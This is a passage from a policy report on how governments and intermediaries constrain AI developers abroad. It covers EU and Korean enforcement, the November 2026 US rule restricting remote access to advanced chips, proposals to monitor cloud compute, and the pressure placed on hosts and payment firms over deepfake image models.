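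British courts have examined that claim most closely, under Britain's version of the same law. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine. It accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring people in Britain, but held that the law did not cover a service used only by foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed. It held that a private company does not fall outside the law just because its customers are foreign governments, and sent the case back to decide the remaining issues.

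European authorities can therefore have good legal arguments and still collect nothing. American courts generally do not enforce another country's fines, so the authorities would need to find Clearview's money or property in Europe. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could put the managers at legal risk if they travel to Europe.

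Clearview did face consequences in the United States, where people whose photographs it had collected sued it, many of them under an Illinois law on biometric data. Clearview did not have enough cash to settle, so in 2025 a court in Chicago approved a deal that gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. The American court's advantage over the Europeans was its power over the company's owners and assets, not a better argument about privacy.

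European authorities also had power over Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the software. Fining customers closes a market to a foreign company without its cooperation, though Clearview's database still contains European faces.

### South Korea's local representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and requires large foreign AI companies without an address in the country to appoint a local representative. A company counts as large if, in the previous year, it had at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in total revenue, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea.

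If the representative breaks its duties under the Act, the law treats the breach as the company's own. The fine for not appointing a representative is small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. A large company will probably comply because it wants a good relationship with the Korean authorities rather than to avoid the fine.

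The EU decides which foreign developers need a local representative mainly by the kind of model, while South Korea decides by the size of the business. A small foreign team that only publishes model weights would usually qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, and it would have too little revenue and too few users to meet South Korea's thresholds.

DeepSeek was much more cooperative in South Korea than in Italy or Germany. In February 2025, while South Korea's privacy regulator was looking into the chatbot, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without the users' consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. Market size does not explain the difference,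 because the EU is a far bigger market. One possible reason is that the Korean regulator offered a quick way back into the app stores, while the European authorities objected to any transfer of data to China without safeguards that DeepSeek would have found hard to provide.

### When access to a market is enough

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on companies elsewhere the "Brussels effect". In her account, foreign companies follow EU rules to keep their European customers, and they often apply the same rules worldwide because making a separate product for Europe would cost more. This requires a large EU market, regulators who can enforce strict rules, and rules about something companies can't move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers.

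Much of this fits companies like OpenAI, which have European subscribers and business customers and would lose a lot of money if the Commission restricted their models. Some of the AI Act's duties are also hard to confine to Europe. A company trains a model once for the whole world, so if it tests the model for dangerous abilities or protects the weights from theft, people outside Europe benefit too.

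Rules about the service built on the model are much easier to confine to one country. DeepSeek removed its app from Italian stores within a day and kept offering it elsewhere. The terms it promised the AGCM appear in Italian only when a user's internet address is Italian. Such rules protect people in the country that makes them but do not change how the company treats anyone else.

A company can also formally withdraw from the European market while its model stays available there. Meta's licence for some Llama models that work with images grants no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The Chinese company Tencent excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences for several of its open-weight Hunyuan models. Europeans can still obtain the files, and the licence will not deter someone who plans to use them to commit a crime.

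If a developer clearly excludes the EU but a European business builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines make that business responsible as the model's provider. The Commission then has a company it can fine, but that company did not train the model and may be unable to document or test it properly. Most businesses would be sensible to choose a different model, so the rule should keep such models out of European products fairly well, but without influencing how their developers train or release them.

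Control over market access gives a government the least power over developers who earn nothing from the people using their models. When a European company pays a cloud provider to run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the developer may not receive any of the money, so it loses little if the EU shuts it out. This could change as Chinese developers sell more of their own services abroad. Z.ai already charges for access to its models, and a company that wants banks and governments in Europe as customers will find it hard to ignore the AI Office. An anonymous team that posts a fine-tuned model for hacking doesn't want those customers, and the EU gains no power over it by requiring a representative or threatening a fine.

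## The US rule of November 2026 on renting out advanced chips

A developer that earns nothing in Europe can ignore the European Commission, but it still needs chips to train its next model, and the best ones depend on American technology. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls (licence requirements for sending goods, software or technology abroad) to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. These controls covered shipping a chip to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent the same chip in Malaysia.

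### Why renting was allowed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, concluded in January 2009 that selling computing power over the internet did not fall under its rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud customer never receives the hardware but can use it remotely to train a model, then download the finished weights and run them locally.

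ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips on to China, which was already illegal. Hess (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was seeking access to Nvidia chips through European cloud companies in early November 2026.

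In 2025, the bureau had tried to narrow the gap by warning that giving Chinese companies access to chips for AI training could require a licence, because the models might serve military intelligence or help develop weapons of mass destruction (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The warning did not clearly cover ordinary commercial training.

Meanwhile the United States loosened its controls on shipping chips. Since January 2026 it has considered licences to sell China some older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a chip's sales in China to half its US sales, and require the buyer to screen its customers so that barred companies can't use the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still couldn't be sold to China, so renting them abroad was the main legal way for a Chinese company to use them.

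### What now needs a licence

The bureau issued the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the bureau used a 2018 law to skip the usual public consultation before the rule took effect, though people can comment until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes an expert who had never seen that happen before.

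The rule applies the licence requirement to the chips themselves and still does not treat renting as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to certain customers. Those customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

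The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires sellers and data centres to check who their customers are and who owns them. A seller gains nothing by not asking, because "knowledge" under US export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials consider applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

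The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and data as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing its Chinese customers between two of its linked sites.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Japanese company buys 5,000 chips for local customers and a year later wants to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The company needs a licence first, because US export rules count a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chips don't move. This applies even if the company bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

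Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests the bureau would deny them new chips, since it has no practical way to take back the old ones. Morrison Foerster points out that the bureau makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, which could worry operators that relied on the 2009 opinion.

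### The threshold in numbers

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP a second. They would take 11 million seconds, or about four months, to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.

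| Training job | Size | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning stage | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 18 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months |
| A model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 FLOP | Just over a year |
| A model at California's threshold | 10^26 FLOP | More than 10 years |

The rule makes it much harder to train a new frontier model on rented chips, but still allows considerable improvement of an existing one. It also limits how a Chinese company can serve customers, because the threshold counts computing power used to run models as well as to train them.

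A developer could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies and combine them, somewhat less efficiently, with low-communication training, the method used to train Covenant-72B. The definition of linked data centres seems to concern how operators connect their sites, so it may not cover connections made by a customer. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how chips are added up among the main points for industry to raise with the bureau.

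### Why American law follows the chip

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a chip can travel from the factory to Malaysia without entering the United States. US export rules still cover it. They apply to American goods anywhere in the world and to many foreign goods that depend on American technology, such as chips made with American equipment, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are normally exempt, but the November rule allows no such exemption, so a Taiwanese server containing the chip is still covered.

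The rule makes an ambitious claim of jurisdiction to prescribe, because it can bind a Malaysian company that deals only with other foreigners. Enforcing it is harder, because American officials cannot search a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore on their own authority. Commerce Department agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 together with Singapore law enforcement, ABC News reports.

The main sanction is commercial, in that an operator that breaks the rule may be unable to buy the next generation of chips. That matters a great deal to a company that plans to stay in business but very little to one set up for a single deal. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and stricter chip licensing against governments that tolerate evasion.

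The rule's effect depends on Washington's willingness to act. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China. A control gives less protection than it appears to on paper if officials can relax it during trade talks.

### Five more countries, and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted to places where they are not allowed. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centre in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence.

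Another part tightens the checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in restricted countries. Otherwise a Chinese company could get round the limits by ordering chips of its own design from a factory elsewhere.

The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule would have divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, and countries under an arms embargo could not have bought them at all. Most others would have had a national cap of about 50,000 H100s or their equivalent through 2027, with ways for trusted companies to get more. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration never enforced the rule.

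The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Since its repeal, the United States has had no standing export control specifically for model weights. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but developers have no published threshold for predicting when it will do so.

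The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips a country could have. The November rule sets no such limit for most countries and instead depends on who uses the chips. Allies may find this easier to accept, but it requires the United States to know much more about the customers of foreign data centres.

### What the rule leaves out

The licence requirement applies to exports and to what happens to chips abroad. If a chip has never left the United States, the rule does not clearly stop its owner from renting it to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by giving the bureau explicit authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security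 Act (RASA)* supports the bill but calls the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

Another gap in the rule is chips that don't come from an American company or its foreign suppliers. China's Huawei makes AI chips and can offer them to data centres abroad. In 2025 the bureau warned that using these chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology without permission. But a Chinese supplier with a Chinese customer has little reason to worry about that warning.

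The rule also does not cover customers based elsewhere. A company headquartered in Singapore with no Chinese parent can rent any number of chips, unless it is acting for a Chinese company.

The licence requirement also doesn't depend on what the customer is training. This part of the rule would not require a licence for a European team to rent 10,000 chips to build a model for hacking, but it would require one for a data centre to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group studying medical scans. Officials can ask about the purpose when they consider an application, but they see applications only for customers from the listed countries. The rule is a way to limit rival countries' computing power, so it affects dangerous models only to the extent that those countries would have trained them on rented American chips.

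### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

A broader proposal would make cloud providers identify their large customers, wherever they come from, and report very large training runs to a government. Banks already do something similar to detect money laundering. The proposal is attractive because cloud providers deal with developers while the authorities can still stop a training run.

Providers already have much of the necessary information. Ansari lists billing records, the types of chip a customer uses, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider counts each customer's chip-hours and raises an alert at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million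 chip-hours. A provider might alert the regulator when a customer reaches two million chip-hours.

Chip-hours alone do not show whether someone is training a model or, say, simulating the weather. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy produces many false alarms when training runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 large jobs were training runs, and the software were 95% accurate on both kinds of job, it would catch 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 of the other jobs.

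The United States came close to adopting a version of this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers, and the department proposed them in January 2024. The rules would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records of how they paid, and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the duty to report training runs. The identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

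Critics of identity checks worry about privacy. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider has to check all of them, and a database of passports and payment details would attract hackers. Companies may also not want a government to know how much computing power they use, because it can reveal their plans. The checks cost money, which small providers can least afford, and customers who dislike them may move to a country without such rules.

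A high threshold avoids many of these objections. At $2 an hour each, 760 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month, so a duty that started at that level would not affect students, dissidents or most small businesses. A provider probably also knows a lot already about a customer who spends that much. The 2024 proposal was easier to criticize because its identity checks covered foreign customers of any size.

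Evasion is harder to solve. A customer can split its work between providers or countries so that no single provider or government sees a large run. Providers could detect this by comparing records, but competitors or governments would then be sharing information about customers, which would worsen the privacy problem. The case for the scheme is strongest for very large runs, which are hard to split without losing efficiency and which only a few companies can host.

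The November rule already requires data centre operators in many countries to identify their larger customers and those customers' owners. If governments later wanted reports on training runs, the operators would have part of the information. For now, the rule does not require them to report a customer from outside the listed countries, however large its training run.

### Checking where a chip is

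The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, is mainly about smuggling. It would require exported AI chips to have some way to verify that nobody has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible ways to do this.

A location signal can work by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can be at most about 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. A smuggler could only make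 the answer arrive later. However, anyone who extracts the key from the chip can defeat the check by having another computer answer from the approved location.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so this is Foster's account alone.

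Much depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Act's March 2026 version would accept "periodic" inspections. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move chips back into the building beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this objection requires little of it.

Even a perfect location check would not have revealed the rentals, because a chip in Malaysia is still at the location listed in its paperwork when the person using it is in Beijing. The remote-access rule, in turn, does little about chips already smuggled into China, so the two measures complement each other.

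### Where the bills stand

In December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Negotiators had put it into the defence bill that Congress passes every year, along with two other measures on chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text came out on 8 December and that both chambers still had to vote.

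Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. This would stop a president from offering the chips as a concession in negotiations. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Location checks would take longer to come into effect than the ban, because the March version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require them.

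### Early effects and objections

Moonshot reacted within days of the rule's announcement by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times gives a late-November price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, a Blackwell chip. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, far more than the threshold allows.

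Moonshot reportedly estimated that losing all its overseas computing power would double the time between its releases. The rule does not go that far, since officials can grant licences and smaller rentals remain legal. If the interval doubled to a year, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add about three months to its average lag behind the frontier, even if each model were as competitive at release as before. Defenders would benefit from the extra time, but other Chinese developers might release comparable models between Moonshot's releases.

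Developers are also trying to manage with less computing power. Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion weights, and may not release it until 2027. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and a new design. Z.ai says it performs like a model three or four times its size.

Some of the cost falls on data centres in Asia, which have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, which is consistent with a drop in Chinese demand but could have other causes. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that restrictions on remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States too. That seems more likely if the restrictions make American companies lose a lot of foreign business than if they affect only a few large Chinese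 customers.

Allied governments objected to the Diffusion Rule because it put caps on friendly countries. The November rule has no caps, but Singapore and Thailand now need licences for chips that Japan can buy freely. The Match Act would also pressure the Netherlands and Japan over their own exports. In July, China's government denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

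Some critics expect Chinese chips to fill the gap. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese competitors. The controls do give Huawei guaranteed customers in China who would otherwise prefer Nvidia. But in November 2026, Moonshot was willing to spend $150 million on Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which suggests it could not get enough chips of similar quality in China.

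That may change, and buyers outside China are already preparing for it. Techkoll reported in December that Malaysia was building two national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. The United States can attach conditions to a chip only while other countries want to buy it. Once Huawei's chips are good and plentiful enough, a data centre in Malaysia could rent them to anyone without US permission.

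## Deepfake image models: acting on hosts, payment firms and users

Licensing data centres does nothing about models that people can make on a home computer. Thousands of people already make models that generate images of a particular real person, often so that others can produce fake sexual pictures of that person. These developers are scattered and mostly anonymous, so governments and campaigners have mainly put pressure on hosting companies, payment firms and the people who use the models.

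### How many models there are

Most of these models are adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change what a larger image model produces. Training an adapter takes little compute because the larger model's weights stay fixed. The larger models are open-weight ones, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, an American site for sharing image models. Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, by which time uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month. An initial check suggested that nearly all models with the tag were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, but the count depends on uploaders using the tag correctly.

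Hawkins and colleagues sorted by hand through 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were models of an identifiable person, and 96% of those targeted women, many of them famous actors or musicians. But more than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers.

According to the model descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues read, a developer can make an adapter with as few as 20 photographs, a good consumer graphics card and about 15 minutes. Such a card performs roughly 10^17 operations in that time, a millionth of the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. A compute threshold low enough to cover these developers would also cover anyone with a gaming computer.

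In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached a similar total using Civitai's own label for models of real people. They counted 33,804 adapters, 15% of all those on the site, and identified 8,243 individuals. The count of individuals leaves out most private people because they used language models to recognise the names.

Both studies measure the supply of models rather than the harm they cause. One download may lead to no images or to thousands, and nobody can observe what people do with a model on their own computers. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and very few had a more explicit tag, but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose.

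### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed the models that could produce them, so users downloaded the models and made the images elsewhere. The site also let users post paid requests for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of these requests were for adapters, which many people can reuse, rather than for single images.

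Civitai could enforce a rule when it wanted to. It reported blocking about 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to make realistic pictures of minors.

In the spring of 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content and real people to satisfy an unnamed payment processor. The processor cut it off anyway, as Maiberg (2025) reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, however innocent. Civitai called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removal that week. It also mentioned the EU AI Act and the new US Take It Down Act, but the payment talks seem to have set the deadline.

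Tips for all 34,439 models came to only about $1,500, so losing payments would hardly have affected their developers. But Civitai had investors and sold memberships and credits for generating images.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is more than either study counted, but five more months of uploads at the December rate would explain most of the difference.

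Users had organised to save copies, and by July 2025 404 Media, a technology news site, had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. They had names such as "Test model", so nobody searching for a celebrity would come across them, but a separate website listed which file was which. The 5,000 are about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, and the share may be higher, since people were still uploading copies. But some models seem to have become unavailable. One member of the archiving project told others that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up", Maiberg reported.

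The reporter found the copies using hashes, codes calculated from a file's contents that are the same for every exact copy. Hugging Face could have checked its files against the same hashes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's article. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a file called "Test model".

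Two later studies confirm that deleted models survive. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts for image models that advertised content the main hosts restrict, mostly sexual content or copyrighted characters. They found 23,947, of which 997 had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through an archive. Only 935 of the total were models of real people. However, the search used words such as "NSFW", and many models of real people are listed only under a name, so the low count does not show that such models have nearly vanished since 2024.

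*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people request and share fake sexual images. Nearly all the links to sexual image models that users posted there led to one archive. Of the models shared through it, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. This does not mean that 63% of all deleted models survive, since people tend to share links that work.

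None of these studies measured whether people made fewer fake sexual images after Civitai's ban. The ban probably made models of celebrities harder to find, but those models are becoming less important because newer tools can turn a single photograph into a sexual image or video without a model trained on that person. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the 24,105 images and videos they collected depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that difference arises because the earlier research covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. A ban on models of particular people does not cover general image editors. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without any attempt to get round their safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used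 for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

### Pressure on other companies

Many Civitai users moved to another host, Tensor.Art. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, like Civitai before it, restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment companies, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported. Payment companies can therefore put pressure on the next commercial host users move to, but not on an archive that sells nothing.

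The makers of the underlying models also have some influence. Stability AI changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit output from 31 July 2025, and Civitai removed Stability AI's main models from its online image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). People who had already downloaded Stable Diffusion could keep using it.

MrDeepFakes, the largest website for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025, after years of operation, when it lost a service provider. Its notice said that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost data (Michigan Public's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish which provider it was or why it had withdrawn.

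App stores have similar power over companies that need to reach phone users. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to a report that Cui and colleagues cite. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). xAI's social network, X, restricted some of the images. French prosecutors, British regulators and 37 American attorneys general were also pressing the company, so it is hard to know how much Apple's threat contributed.

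"Nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, are easier to sue than people who post models, because they need customers and a way to take payments. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram.

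Nudify sites stayed in business after the San Francisco lawsuit. In an investigation cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Alexios Mantzarlis and Santiago Lakatos estimated in July 2025 that 85 of these sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month and might be earning up to $36 million a year. The estimate counts visitors rather than visits, so it doesn't show whether traffic fell after the lawsuit. Mantzarlis and Lakatos also found that the sites depended on large companies. Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them, and 54 let users sign in with a Google account.

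### Laws on making, sharing and supplying

Most of the laws concern images and the people who make or share them, and apply only indirectly, if at all, to someone who publishes a model.

| Law | What it targets | Does it cover someone who only publishes a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, signed May 2025 | Publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms must also remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | No, because a model is not an image |
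| UK offence of sharing, in force since 2024 | Sharing such images or threatening to | No |
| UK offence of creating, in force since February 2026 | Making such an image of an adult or asking someone else to | Not directly |
| Minnesota's ban, passed in 2026 | Offering "nudification" technology | Possibly, if a court treats the model as such technology |

The British government said in January 2026 that it would ban the supply of nudification tools. Its Crime and Policing Bill already included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce sexual abuse images of children. Such an offence covers the model itself, so prosecutors would not need to find an image made with it.

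The first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act received 15 years in September 2026, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). His crimes included threats of violence and involved both real and AI-generated images. The Act's maximum for publishing an image of an adult is two years, so most of his sentence probably reflects his other crimes. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized the addresses of two deepfake websites, the first public seizure under the Act, according to *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Image Websites* (ThaiCERT, 2026). Both addresses ended in ".com", which an American company administers, so the department could seize them regardless of where the operators lived. The operators can reopen at another address, but they lose visitors who know only the old one.

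We can't tell from either case how many people the law has deterred. Victims in the United States may also get a stronger right to sue under the DEFIANCE Act. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House had not scheduled a vote as of late November 2026, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026).

Minnesota's law goes furthest in targeting the technology, and xAI has sued to block it as a violation of free speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused for the second time to suspend the law during the case (Longworth, 2026, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI*). The judge found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, but he has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional. The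 technology blog Techdirt, which is often critical of Musk, argues that the law is far too broad because it counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even if the person in the picture consented. The second objection is serious, because consent separates abuse from lawful adult material, and a narrower law would be easier to defend.

### Why pressure on intermediaries works, and where it stops

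The 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues counted came from 2,804 accounts. A government would have to identify each uploader to stop them one at a time, and many would live abroad. Civitai was a single company with a known address, and it needed to accept card payments, so one decision by its payment processor led to the removal of more than 50,000 models. Hosts and payment companies are intermediaries, businesses that stand between developers and users, as are the cloud providers that rent out chips.

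Some intermediaries have faced no action. Wang and colleagues found that two companies were offering 3,930 of the models in their study as online services, so customers could use them without downloading them. Those companies could check models before offering them. Hosts could also share the hashes of files they have removed, which would catch exact copies but not altered ones.

Copies that pass directly between users are much harder to stop, because no company handles them. An archive that takes no payments and publishes no rules is also hard to pressure, because it has little to lose. Even a willing host has trouble detecting models of private individuals, because its software will not recognise their faces or names. The host could require proof of consent for every model of a real person, and Civitai says it is working on standards for this.

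Payment companies also make rules without answering to anyone outside the business. Civitai's ban removed models of Vladimir Putin that people could have used for satire, along with fan art of Indiana Jones. Fansly, a subscription site for adult material, banned much of the content made by furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and blamed payment companies' rules, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*. Civitai users could not challenge the payment processor, which the site never named, in the way that xAI could challenge Minnesota's law in court. Governments could reduce this problem by defining in law what intermediaries must remove and giving users a right of appeal.

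Removing models can reduce abuse even though determined people will often still find them, because many users are not determined or skilled. On the 4chan board, most people asked a small group of experienced users to make images for them. If fewer models are easy to find and fewer services accept cards, some would-be abusers will give up, and the images that others make may reach fewer people. Maiberg reported one anecdote of this kind, in which a prolific maker of such images complained on Telegram that Civitai's removals had affected him. Each image prevented spares someone harm, so a ban can be worthwhile even if some people evade it. This argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, because a single determined user might be enough.

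## Project Glasswing: giving defenders a head start

Pressure on hosts and payment companies can't remove every copy of a dangerous model, but defenders can make the model less useful to attackers by fixing the weaknesses it would exploit. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called for more of this preparation alongside controls on the models themselves. In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for using the delay before a capability spreads to prepare for it. Anthropic put a version of this idea into practice with Project Glasswing in April 2026.

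### Why delay a capability that will spread anyway

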